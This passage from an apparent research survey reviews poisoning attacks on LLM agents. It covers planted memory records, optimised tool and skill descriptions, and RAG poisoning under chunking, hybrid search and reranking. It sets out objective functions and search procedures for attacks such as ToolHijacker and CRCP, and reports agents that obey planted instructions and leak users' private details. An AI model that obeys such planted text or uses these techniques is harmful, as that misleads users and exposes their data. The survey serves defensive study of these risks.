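| Ordinary queries | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, patient IDs | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| EHRAgent, medicines | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| RAP with GPT-4o | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Only the patient-ID attack weakened much. Its injection rate also fell, to 82.2%, although Dong and colleagues write that injection stayed above 90% throughout. They suggest that questions about patients are short and follow the same pattern, so a genuine record about another patient can be almost as similar to the query as a planted one. The name of a medicine or product probably changes a question's embedding more than an ID number does.

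None of the ordinary queries mentioned the victim term, though, and a working hospital's memory would contain genuine records about the same patient. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave a health-records agent six genuine earlier records, two of them about the victim. The attack rate fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o mini and from 52.94% to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the agent retrieved ten records per query instead of three, the rates rose to 38% and 27% respectively, because planted records that had ranked too low now reached the model.

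This experiment probably overstates the protection. It covered one pair of patients and one question, and the attacker sent only two attack queries before the main test. The retriever also ranked records by how many single-character edits separated them from the query, instead of using embeddings. The stored queries still contained the attacker's added statements, and that extra text greatly lowers their rank under this method.

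Sunil and colleagues expect an attack on a real hospital system to be very difficult because its memory could hold millions of records. But Chang and colleagues' experiments with documents suggest that the number of records matters less than how closely the best genuine ones match the query. A new patient may have no genuine records to outrank a poisoned one, however large the memory is.

### Attacks through files, web pages and email

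An attacker who isn't a user has to rely on material that the agent reads. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) used a project's documentation to plant records in the memory of the data-analysis agent of MetaGPT, a framework for building software with AI agents. The records look like past successes and recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or uploading data to an outside server. They contain no trigger, because the attack relies on the agent's tendency to copy whatever worked before.

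Srivastava and He worded the poisoned records by hand to resemble common tasks so that the agent would retrieve them, but didn't optimise them numerically. The agent searched its memory by embedding and by shared keywords, keeping the top three results from each search. The memory held 110 records, 10 of them poisoned. Over 12 test queries, the agent retrieved 48 records, 23 of them poisoned. A planted record needed to rank high in only one of the two searches, which Srivastava and He think helped the attack.

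Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopted the shortcuts, but the rates they report cover only retrieval, not how often the agent followed the bad advice. The poisoned records also competed for retrieval in an artificial store. The agent ran code from the attacker's file, and that code built the whole store, including the 100 genuine-looking records. Someone who can get an agent to run code already has more direct ways to do harm.

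In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that browse the web. They tried to make a planted instruction affect later tasks on any subject, and tested this with two kinds of memory.

The simpler kind of memory keeps only the most recent text and drops the oldest when full. It doesn't use retrieval, so the attacker has to keep the planted instruction from being dropped. The instruction tells the agent to revisit the attacker's page during every task, and each visit adds a fresh copy. After three exposures, the instruction remained in memory for all 20 later rounds, while ordinary injections disappeared once the memory filled up.

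The second kind is a searchable store, and here the researchers did design the instruction to be retrieved. They describe surrounding it with sentences on various common subjects, so that copies of it would be similar to many different queries. When the store held 3,000 entries and the agent retrieved 50, about 23 of those were malicious, even though the later tasks were unrelated to the attack.

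That result took 300 visits to malicious pages, which left about 240 copies in the store. Ordinary injections left about 100, so some of the advantage may come from the number of copies rather than their wording. Torres, Shrestha and Misra object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that simply removing duplicates would defeat such an attack. Yang and colleagues also describe a single exposure compromising a medical agent and a shopping agent, but these are case studies without success rates.

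Torres and colleagues' own attack, GhostWriter, needs just one email or calendar invitation. It is also the clearest case here of numerical optimisation for later retrieval. The attacker guesses what the user will ask, finds a group T of emails on that subject in a public collection, and rewrites the planted message p until this score passes a threshold:

score(p) = (1/|T|) × Σᵢ cos(E(p), E(qᵢ))

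Here the qᵢ are the emails in the group. The attacker therefore targets the centre of a subject, much as GASLITE does, but keeps the message in readable prose. The attacker and the agents used different embedding models.

The test memories held a simulated working week of emails, invitations and meetings, including deadlines that changed. These memories were small, but more realistic than empty ones. The planted content reached memory in 98% of cases on average. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform what they store, ever lost it. These two systems also tended to retrieve it less often, with rates as low as 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 65% on Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues think these models rewrote the message less accurately, so it matched the expected request less closely.

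Content from outside may do more damage in memory than content from users. A second 2026 paper, also called *MemPoison* but separate from the trigger attack, tested ten agents without defences. Poisoned memories moved their answers towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases, and entries that arrived through tools or other agents had a stronger effect than those from user input.

### Where summarising stops an injection

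Summarising what an agent stores can stop an attack before retrieval begins. When Yang and colleagues stored the web agent's history word for word, the *Zombie Agents* attack succeeded about 77% of the time. The rate fell to about 12% when the agent instead stored its reflections on each task, and to between 3% and 15% when it stored distilled lessons.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, traced where injections stop by putting a unique code in each planted instruction and checking for it at four stages: when an agent read the content, when it wrote to memory, when a second agent read that memory, and when the second agent sent a report to the attacker. In the main test of this chain, the first agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary of it.

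All five models received the injection every time, but their summaries differed widely. The code reached memory in none of 40 runs with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-mini stored it in 3 of 20 runs. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek Chat v3 stored it every time, and the second agent then acted on it every time. Whether summarising protects memory therefore depends on which model writes the summary.

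A model that seems safe when it writes summaries to memory may still obey a planted instruction when it reads them. In a small follow-up with PDF files, Claude Haiku 4.5 read GPT-4o mini's summary from memory and carried out the planted instruction in two of three runs. GPT-4o mini never acted on a summary it had written itself, but it acted on DeepSeek's in all three runs. Wang and Zhang suspect that DeepSeek copied the instruction exactly, while GPT-4o mini paraphrased it into something weaker. With three runs per combination, these results are only leads for further tests.

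In all 24 runs where the researchers had placed instructions in memory beforehand, DeepSeek ignored them, but it obeyed instructions in tool results in all eight runs. Wang and Zhang suggest that it trusts stored records less than live results. Yet in the web-page test, the second DeepSeek agent also read the instruction from memory and obeyed it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

These experiments did not test ranking, because the second agent looked up the stored summary directly. The code also shows only whether that string survived, and a summary could lose the code but still keep a false claim from the same page. Wang and Zhang used undisguised instructions, which a summariser can easily recognise as out of place. The earlier *MemPoison* attack shows that entries can survive selective storage if the attacker makes them look like the sort of information the memory system is designed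 to keep.

### Attempts against deployed assistants

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) cites a demonstration of this kind of attack on Google's Gemini. The attack used an instruction to call a tool at a later moment, and it left malicious content in Gemini's memory across sessions. The paper promotes a rival memory system and mentions the case only briefly. The demonstration also doesn't show that criminals or companies use the method.

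Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "numerous real-world attempts" to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories, which Microsoft found through public web pages and signals from its Defender security products. Websites offered buttons that promised an AI summary of the page. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt also included an instruction to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

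In *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The attackers were businesses promoting themselves, and tools for making links containing such prompts were freely available. (An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives "over 50 companies", which seems to confuse prompts with companies.) The count covers attempts, not how many assistants saved the instruction or later changed a recommendation because of it.

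Microsoft's researchers also identified two other routes, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*: hidden text in documents, emails or web pages, and prompts that users are persuaded to paste in. The trend they observed, however, involved the buttons. A button has an advantage over a poisoned web page because its instruction arrives as part of the user's own prompt, so the attack doesn't depend on the model treating retrieved content as a command. It may not need text optimised for retrieval either, because a note that a certain company is a trusted source for financial advice is already relevant to the user's next question about money.

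## How can a tool description win both the search and the choice?

A company that plants a recommendation in an assistant's memory wants the assistant to prefer its product. A tool's publisher can seek the same advantage more directly, because agents choose tools by reading the descriptions their developers wrote. The description has to get the tool onto the retriever's shortlist and then get the model to select it.

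When an agent answers a question, it can combine several texts, and PoisonedRAG's false passages support one another. But when it selects a tool, the model has to name one, so a planted description competes with every genuine description on the shortlist. Unlike a planted passage, a planted description can include some persuasion and still look normal, because developers write tool descriptions to tell the model when to use their tool.

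The search is also less of an obstacle, because an accurate description of a tool already resembles the requests the tool could handle. The bare instructions that Chang and colleagues planted, by contrast, never reached the top five results.

### Practising on an imitation of the target

ToolHijacker, the attack by Shi and colleagues, is designed for a no-box attacker, who can only publish a tool document that ends up in the agent's library. The attacker picks a task, such as checking the weather, but doesn't know how users will word their requests, which other tools are in the library, or how many tools the retriever returns.

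The attacker therefore practises on a shadow system, using some invented wordings of the task (five in the main tests). Let q₁ to q_m be these wordings, D′ the shadow library and LLM′ the shadow model. The attacker looks for the tool document d that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/m) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM′(qᵢ, top-k(qᵢ, D′ ∪ {d})) = d ]

This is the success rate on the shadow system. The attacker writes the tool's name by hand and, as in PoisonedRAG, splits its description into a retrieval part, R, and a payload part, S.

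In the gradient-free version, the attacker asks a language model to describe a tool that could handle all the invented requests, and uses the answer as R. The gradient-based version starts from that text and uses HotFlip to raise the whole description's average similarity to the requests, as measured by the shadow retriever.

### Two ways to write the payload part

To optimise S, the attacker gives the shadow model a shortlist of the planted tool and several shadow tools for each invented wording. The planted tool is always on the shortlist, so the optimisation doesn't check whether a change to S would lower the tool's rank in retrieval.

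The gradient-free version is a tree search that starts from a first draft of S:

1. An attacker model writes several variants of each draft still in the running.
2. The shadow model chooses a tool for every invented wording, once with each variant in the planted description.
3. The attacker counts how many wordings led the shadow model to choose the planted tool.
4. If a variant works for every wording, the search stops. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the variants with the highest counts and returns to step 1, giving the attacker model these counts and the shadow model's replies as feedback.

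This search needs only the shadow model's choices, so a commercial model can serve as the shadow. The gradient-based version needs a shadow model with known parameters. It swaps tokens in S to reduce three losses. The alignment loss is low when the shadow model is likely to give the complete reply that selects the planted tool:

L₁ = −log P(target reply | input containing S)

The consistency loss applies the same idea to the tool's name alone:

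L₂ = −log P(tool name | input containing S)

The complete reply includes formatting that the model would produce whichever tool it picked, so L₂ puts extra weight on the words that depend on that choice. The perplexity loss, L₃, works like AgentPoison's coherence loss and should keep S readable.

The attacker minimises L₁ + α × L₂ + β × L₃, summed over all the wordings, where α and β are weights. During the search, the attacker also introduces the wordings gradually and varies the planted tool's position on the shortlist so that S doesn't depend on one position.

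### How often models chose the planted tool

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on MetaTool, a library with 199 genuine tools, and ToolBench, which has 9,650. They chose seven tasks for each library, wrote 100 new wordings of each task and planted one tool document per task. The retriever returned five tools each time, and on MetaTool these always included the planted one. On ToolBench, they included it 95% of the time for the gradient-free version of the attack and 97% for the gradient-based version.

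The table shows how often GPT-4o then chose the planted tool, as a share of all queries. JudgeDeceiver is an earlier attack that makes a model acting as a judge prefer a particular answer.

| Attack | MetaTool | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five handwritten injections | 32.1% | 29.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted to tools | 37.3% | 80.0% |
| ToolHijacker, gradient-free | 96.4% | 85.1% |
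| ToolHijacker, gradient-based | 91.9% | 84.4% |

Success rates ranged from 70% to 100% across the eight target models. Claude 3 Haiku was the hardest to influence on average. On ToolBench, the gradient-free version's conditional success rate on GPT-4o was about 89%, so some failures happened in the search and others in the choice.

ToolHijacker beats PoisonedRAG by a very large margin on MetaTool but by only about five points on ToolBench. Each percentage comes from seven planted documents, however many wordings the researchers tried, so one document that always failed would lower that percentage by 14 points. The five-point lead is therefore weak evidence that ToolHijacker is better on large libraries.

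Shi and colleagues attribute the failure of the handwritten injections to poor retrieval. That can't be the whole explanation. More competing tools should make retrieval harder, but the simplest injection, a direct order to name the tool, succeeded 4% of the time against 199 genuine tools and 27% against 9,650.

To see what each part contributes, the researchers removed R or S for a single MetaTool task, with GPT-4o as the target.

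| Description | Gradient-free: shortlisted, chosen | Gradient-based: shortlisted, chosen |
|---|---|---|
| R and S | 100%, 99% | 100%, 95% |
| R alone | 100%, 5% | 100%, 0% |
| S alone | 65%, 63% | 99%, 16% |

R alone always reached the shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it only 5% of the time in the gradient-free version. Five equally attractive tools would get 20% each, so a plain functional description did worse than chance. With the gradient-free S alone, GPT-4o chose the tool nearly every time it appeared on the shortlist. The gradient-based S alone nearly always reached the shortlist but was seldom chosen, probably because the attacker had optimised its tokens to work after R.

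In further tests on the same task, the gradient-free version depended less on a realistic shadow system. When the attacker practised with only one rival on the shortlist, success fell by 16 points for the gradient-free version and 50 for the gradient-based one as the target's shortlist grew from one tool to five. The gradient-based version succeeded 32% of the time with one invented wording and 98% with seven, while the gradient-free version stayed at or above 92% regardless of the number of wordings. Across all pairs of shadow and target models, the lowest success rate was 70% for the gradient-free version and 34% for the gradient-based one.

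### Attractive descriptions without a command

An attacker may not need to tell the model to choose the tool. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, had a language model invent names, descriptions and parameter lists that would simply make a tool look useful. They tested each version on sample tasks and measured p, the share of tasks for which the agent called the tool. If a version was developed from an earlier one with share p₀, its score is:

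V = p + λ × (p − p₀)

The search favours versions that are still improving, and λ sets how much improvement counts. With λ = 0.5, a version that rose from 50% to 70% scores 0.80 and beats one that stayed at 75%.

They tested four models on ten simulated jobs, such as managing a portfolio. When the attacker knew the agent's field and tools, the agents called the planted tool 81% to 96% of the time. Without that knowledge, the rates were 83% on Gemma 3, 77% on Llama 3.3, 39% on Qwen 2.5 and 23% on GPT-4o mini. The range of 81% to 95% in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to a well-informed attacker. In the informed setting, optimisation added only 4 to 12 points over simply asking a language model for an attractive tool, which achieved rates of 72% to 90%.

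In *ToolTweak* (2025), Sneh, Yan and colleagues studied competition between real tools on ten tasks, each with five suitable tools, so a tool with no advantage should get 20% of the requests. An attacker model repeatedly rewrote one tool's name and description based on how often the agent chose it. The tool's average share rose to 82% on DeepSeek Chat and 74% on GPT-OSS, but only to 34% on Llama 3.1 and about 50% on the other three models. These figures use the best version from each series of rewrites, so they may be slightly too high.

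A fixed advertising text did better than this search on five of the six models and reached 89% on Grok 3 Mini. It praised the tool, claimed endorsements and recommended calling it whenever possible. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that adding a single sentence of this kind made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical one. A tool's name also affects the choice. When Sneh and colleagues compared two tools that were identical except for the final digit of their names, the model chose one far more often.

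### Do the attacks still work on newer models?

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, repeated several attacks on GPT-5 and Qwen3.8-27B and added their own, called TSA. TSA starts with reworded copies of a genuine tool's description and has a language model revise them. It gives the model earlier successes and failures, along with a measure of how natural each text is. GAPMA, another attack in the comparison, rewrites a description using fixed rules borrowed from advertising.

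The researchers gave each agent ten tools without a search, so the table covers only the choice. It shows how often the agent picked the planted tool over the genuine one it imitated, first on TSABench, the researchers' own collection of real tools, and then on MetaTool.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| GAPMA | 36%, 51% | 25%, 34% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 67%, 64% | 74%, 51% |
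| ToolHijacker | 81%, 89% | 72%, 62% |
| TSA | 92%, 90% | 75%, 75% |

The attacker had optimised the last three on Llama 3.3, so the results also show that the texts transfer to other models. But a planted tool would sometimes be chosen even without advertising. Dai and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.7% with ten tools and no attack. If the attacker planted an exact copy of the right tool, the two would presumably split those choices, with about 41% each. Compared with that 41%, GAPMA's advertising had little or no effect in most tests, while ToolHijacker and TSA still gave a clear advantage.

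TSA was somewhat less effective with more competition. On Llama 3.3, its success rate fell from about 88% to 80% when the number of tools doubled to 20. It succeeded 76% of the time when three genuine tools could do the job, and 95% when the attacker planted three tools.

It is less clear whether newer models are harder to influence. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studies tools that web pages offer to agents, compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average success rate of three of the five attacks that relied on a description's wording was 13 to 18 percentage points lower on the newer models. One attack stayed at 36%, and one never worked on any model. The newer models also differed widely from each other, with one wording succeeding 78% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 38% on Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks that relied only on the malicious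 tool being present still succeeded at least 94% of the time on average.

By contrast, *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites tests in which more capable models were often easier to exploit. The tests used MCPTox, a set of 1,348 malicious cases on 45 real servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The findings may not conflict, because the attacks differ and a newer model isn't always more capable, but neither supports the idea that better models alone will solve the problem.

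### Where persuasion ends and injection begins

Shi and colleagues call ToolHijacker a prompt injection attack but say that its descriptions contain no obvious instructions. Dai and colleagues, however, report that its texts contain strong commands to choose the tool. When people ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6), ToolHijacker's averaged 2.68, compared with 4.03 for genuine ones and 4.00 for TSA's. Each group generated its own texts, so both may be right about them. The gradient-free search scores a text only by how often the shadow model chooses the tool, so it doesn't penalize commands.

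Whether a description contains a command doesn't determine whether it is poisoned. The description of a genuine weather tool may include an instruction to use it for weather questions, which the user would want the model to follow. A false claim that a tool is the most accurate one available contains no instruction but can still mislead the model.

A better test is how the text affects the comparison between tools. A command to pick one tool whatever the others offer is injection, because it is meant to replace the comparison the user wants the model to make. An invented endorsement is closer to knowledge poisoning, since it gives the model false evidence for that comparison. Accurate advertising is neither, though it can take business from equally good tools. Sneh and colleagues compare this to search engine optimisation.

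Much of the fixed advertising's effect in Sneh and colleagues' tests came from its tone. When the agent rewrote every description in neutral language before choosing, the advertised tool's share of selections on Grok 3 Mini fell from 89% to 23%, close to chance. ToolTweak's texts kept more of their advantage, with their share on DeepSeek Chat falling from 82% to 49%. The attacker model had been encouraged to build its bias into factual claims, which probably survive neutral rewriting better than praise does.

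*Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) studies a stricter setting, in which the attacker can't use any explicit instruction to select the tool. The attacker publishes a tool and a reusable prompt whose wording fits the tool's description. Like AgentPoison, this attack requires influence over the query, because a user has to adopt the attacker's prompt.

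In TSA, the attacker's description imitates an honest one so closely that people can hardly tell them apart. An honest developer could publish the same text. The attack lies in what the tool does once the agent calls it, which the description doesn't reveal.

### When skills have to compete in a search

Many agents now also load skills, which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts to run. The agent normally sees only a skill's name and description until it decides to load the rest. Public registries hold so many skills that a search has to narrow them down first.

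Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, studied 100 popular skills from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. They added about 20 tokens to each skill's instruction file, choosing the tokens with a search that needed only similarity scores from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The altered skill scored higher than its original 86% of the time. When ranked against 20 skills from its category, it reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time.

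Tokens optimised on other embedding models by the same method put the skill in the OpenAI model's top ten in 50% of cases. A skill placed at random among 20 would get there about as often, so the tokens gave no visible advantage in rank, though they usually raised the score.

Real registries also consider popularity. The researchers therefore tested a ranking formula like ClawHub's:

score = keyword match + embedding similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

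If the logarithm is natural, doubling a skill's downloads adds only about 0.055 to its score, so a small gain in similarity can offset a large difference in popularity. Altered skills with an average number of downloads beat the baseline 74% of the time. Newly published skills with no downloads beat it 94% of the time at launch but only 40% after an hour, presumably because competing skills had gained downloads.

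To test the choice, Saha and colleagues changed only a skill's description and showed the agent both versions. On average, four models chose the altered version in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from two equally good options. The researchers tested the search and the choice separately, so these figures don't give an end-to-end success rate.

*Surviving the Router* (Najjar, Scionis and colleagues, 2026) measured both retrieval and harmful action. An attack succeeded only if the router, the search component that ranks skills, put the planted skill ahead of about 2,000 others and GPT-5.4 then ran the script that came with it. Earlier experiments had assumed that the agent had already loaded the skill. Adding the router reduced the success rate of existing attacks by 87% to 97%, so an injection that works 80% of the time once loaded would succeed on about 2% to 10% of tasks.

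Their own attack, CORSA, revises a skill in two stages. It first rewards versions that rank first for as many related tasks as possible, then versions that rank first and also get the agent to run the script. The second reward is 1 only if both happen:

reward = (1 if the skill ranks first, otherwise 0) × (1 if the script runs, otherwise 0)

Starting with this reward would give the search little guidance, because nearly every early version would score zero. An existing attack, SkillJect, ranked first for about 11% of tasks, and CORSA more than doubled that rate. CORSA's rate is still far below ToolHijacker's rate for reaching a shortlist, but CORSA's test was much stricter because only first place counted. One skill also had to serve 3 to 13 different tasks, whereas each ToolHijacker document served different wordings of one task.

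An attacker who can publish many tools can instead fill the whole shortlist. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) does this by spreading planted tools across the range of likely requests. The model then has no genuine tool to choose, so the planted descriptions don't have to be more persuasive than any rival's. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time on ToolBench when planted tools made up 1% of the library. But 1% of a 10,000-tool library is about 100 tools, which a platform could notice more easily than one.

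### What the attacker gains

Once an agent picks a tool, it fills in the tool's arguments, or inputs. Mo and colleagues gave each agent a made-up user profile with 11 personal details and told it not to disclose them. The planted tool had arguments that called for such details. On Llama 3.3, the agent called the tool 94.8% of the time, and the leakage score was also 94.8%. On GPT-4o mini, the figures were 81.4% and 81.1%. Agents that called the tool therefore nearly always disclosed the requested details, usually while still completing the user's task.

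The model reads the tool's result before taking its next step, so the attacker can also put false information or new instructions there. This text doesn't have to rank well in any search. Yang and colleagues used a single poisoned tool result to plant instructions in memory, and such a result could come from this kind of tool.

The greatest danger may be the tool's code. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack of this kind needs a user to install the tool, an agent to select it and harmful code to run. ToolHijacker addresses only selection, since it assumes the library already contains the tool. If installation is unlikely, a selection rate of 96% is a poor measure of the overall risk.

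A tool that runs on the user's device normally has the same file access as the agent. It may be able to read or change the agent's memory, its document collection and stored passwords, but it sees the user's request only if the agent passes it on. Hu and colleagues list 13 harmful behaviours, including stealing credentials, deleting records, encrypting files and using up computing power. Another is inserting records into the agent's memory or document collection, which gives an outsider the write access that AgentPoison assumes.

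To see how easily attackers could produce such tools, the researchers had language models write the code, and a program checked that each tool worked as intended and differed from earlier ones. With the four commercial models whose prices they report, a working tool cost between $0.013 and $0.033 on average. They built 1,300 tools whose only function was harmful and hid harmful functions in 5,727 real tools. The detectors they tried missed many of these tools and raised many false alarms.

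A planted tool description can do damage once it reaches the model's context, even if the agent never chooses that tool. An agent connected to several MCP servers may read all their tool descriptions together, so text about one tool can influence how the model uses another. *MindGuard* (2025) distinguishes attacks that cause an unrelated tool call from those that change the arguments of the correct call, such as the recipient of a payment. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) shows that the description of a minor tool can lead an agent to misuse a more powerful one.

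### What researchers have found in real marketplaces

Attackers publish harmful tools. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious by observing their behaviour. One actor, who imitated known brands with a standard template, accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity. The platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and identified 82 that hid a harmful function behind a useful one. People reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills, so the true number may be higher.

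Individual registries have sometimes had far higher rates. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report by Cisco that a campaign called ClawHavoc planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. Those figures imply a total of about 4,000 skills, but Saha and colleagues put ClawHub at 64,000 in May 2026, so the 20% doesn't apply to the registry at that size. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in an older copy of ClawHub, but they hadn't had time to check everything their detectors flagged.

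Automatic warnings are a poor guide to how common attacks are. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that ClawHub marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%, but these gaps may reflect false alarms as much as real differences. *SkillProbe* (2026) repeats a widely cited figure that 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone might exploit, and most developers who leave one in their code presumably don't mean any harm.

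The known attacks also look simpler than those in the experiments. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns and did what malicious software packages have long done, such as stealing passwords. Imitating a trusted brand helps a skill get installed and chosen even without a shadow system or optimisation. These cases are good evidence that attackers can get harmful tools into marketplaces, but not that they already use methods like ToolHijacker to make agents choose them.

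## Do these attacks work in whole systems with ordinary queries?

Researchers ran most of the experiments described so far on simplified systems. The retriever received the query that the attacker had prepared for, compared it with complete passages and gave the top few to the model. A deployed agent may word the search request itself, and its software has usually split long documents into pieces. The search may match keywords as well as embeddings, and a reranker may reorder the results. Genuine texts compete with the planted one throughout. Any of these steps can remove a planted text, but some can also raise its rank.

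### When the agent rewrites the question

Planted text that copies a question matches that question closely but matches other wordings less well. Suppose the attacker copies a question about claiming back travel costs, and the agent searches for "reimbursement procedure". The question and the search are related but share no words, so the planted text loses some of its advantage over genuine emails about reimbursement.

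Chang and colleagues tested planted emails containing a copied question on email agents that often reworded the user's query. In four of five tests on GPT-4o, the planted email still reached the top five results every time. In the fifth, the payload was an instruction to spread a phishing message, and the email reached the top five only 56% of the time, presumably because the payload was too far from the subject of the question for the copy to compensate. Replacing the copy with ten optimised tokens raised the average similarity from 0.70 to 0.77, and the retriever then returned the email every time.

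A planted text can be retrieved even if it matches only part of the query. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* tested 162 long queries from SciFact, a small collection of scientific abstracts, with five texts planted for each query. When the planted texts contained only two random words from the query, at least one reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four words, about 40% of the usable words in each query, the figure was 89.5%. The experiment varied how many of the query's words the attacker knew and left the query unchanged. An agent that rewrites the query and keeps only some of the user's words should weaken the match in a similar way, so a planted text that copies the user's question would be less reliable but could still be retrieved.

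### When software splits documents into chunks

Most systems split long documents into chunks and compute an embedding for each one. If the retrieval part ends up in one chunk and the payload in the next, the search may find a chunk that contains no payload. An attacker can avoid this by planting a text short enough to fit into one chunk. Splitting can also help an attacker, because one long email about a dozen subjects becomes a dozen chunks, each able to match a different question.

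Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how adding both chunking and a reranker to a system affects attack success. Without these steps, three earlier attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time across three collections and six models. With both, PoisonedRAG succeeded 12% to 17% of the time and Joint-GCG 27% to 37%.

To explain the drop, they divide the similarity score of the planted document's best chunk by that of the whole document. They found that a reranker reliably selects a chunk only when this ratio is at least about 0.7. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.32.

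That figure is surprisingly low. PoisonedRAG's text begins with a copy of the question, and questions in the Natural Questions collection average about nine words, so a typical question fits in a 128-character chunk. A chunk made up mostly of the question should match the query better than the whole document does, so the ratio should be above 1. The result may therefore depend on how the researchers built or split the planted documents. The chunks were also very short, at roughly 20 English words. By contrast, Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages about Harry Potter still worked after a chat application had split the novels around them.

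Nie and colleagues also built an attack called CRCP for systems that use both steps. It splits the planted document in several ways during optimisation and looks for wording that makes this quantity large:

λ₁ × retrieval score + λ₂ × reranker score + λ₃ × coherence − λ₄ × sensitivity to chunk boundaries

The λs are weights. Coherence measures how closely the words in a chunk relate to the query, and the last term measures how much the retrieval score changes when a chunk boundary moves. The aim is for each chunk to make sense and contain the false answer on its own.

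CRCP succeeded 89% to 96% of the time with chunking and reranking in place. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 92% to 56% without the reranker term, 43% without the coherence term and 61% without the boundary term. An attack optimised for retrieval alone reached 14%. CRCP's attacker needs models similar to the target's, or at least access to the reranker's scores, so these results don't apply to an outsider who knows nothing about the system. But they suggest that older attacks have low success rates partly because they were optimised for a simpler system.

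### When the search also matches keywords

Many systems combine embeddings with a keyword search such as BM25, which gives a text a higher score the more of the query's words it contains, especially rare ones. The combination is called hybrid search. One common method combines the two rankings:

score = 1 / (60 + rank by keywords) + 1 / (60 + rank by embedding)

Suppose optimised tokens rank a planted text first in the embedding results, but the text shares too few words with the query to appear in the keyword results. It scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A genuine text that ranks 20th in both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, and ranks above it. If the planted text contains a copy of the query and ranks first in both lists, it scores 2/61, or about 0.033, which is the highest possible score.

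Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. Each attack used two planted documents, optimised with gradients on embeddings, and both had to reach the top five search results. They did so in 38% of the attacks when the search used only embeddings and in none when it also matched keywords (hybrid search). Adding keywords to the documents after optimisation didn't help.

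When Thornton optimised the two documents for both kinds of search at once, both documents reached the top five in 20% to 44% of trials. The trials used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so the rates may be lower in the full collection.

On a sample of Wikipedia articles, by contrast, all 25 attacks got both documents into the top five, with or without keyword search. Thornton still reports a success rate of 0%, because the planted documents also appeared for harmless queries and so failed the test for staying hidden. Appearing for harmless queries makes the documents easier to detect, but the harmful text still reaches the model.

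Hybrid search seems to be an obstacle mainly for retrieval parts made of odd tokens, and much less of one for the simplest method, copying the query. The stress test on SciFact also included planted texts that contained the full query followed by an unrelated instruction. One such text per query was enough to reach the top ten for every query on SciFact and for 89% on NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts. Both collections are small, with about 5,200 and 3,600 documents.

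### When a reranker reorders the results

An embedding model processes the query and the text separately. A reranker usually processes them together, which takes longer but gives a better estimate of whether the text answers the query. Meaningless tokens that happen to produce a useful embedding should therefore rank lower after reranking.

*SilentRetrieval* is an attack whose documents keep as much of their original meaning as possible. In tests, a small reranker lowered the share of attacks that reached the top ten results from 84.6% to 73.2%, and larger rerankers lowered it to about 68%. With hybrid search and reranking combined, 67.3% still reached the top ten, and the attack changed the model's answer 41.5% of the time.

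Rerankers offer less protection against a well-written false passage. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), a study of defences against poisoned passages, found that rerankers consistently gave such passages high scores because the passages contained a clear answer to the query. A reranker scores relevance, and a wrong answer can be as relevant as a right one. As a comparison defence, the researchers removed the passage the reranker ranked highest, on the grounds that it was the most likely to be poisoned.

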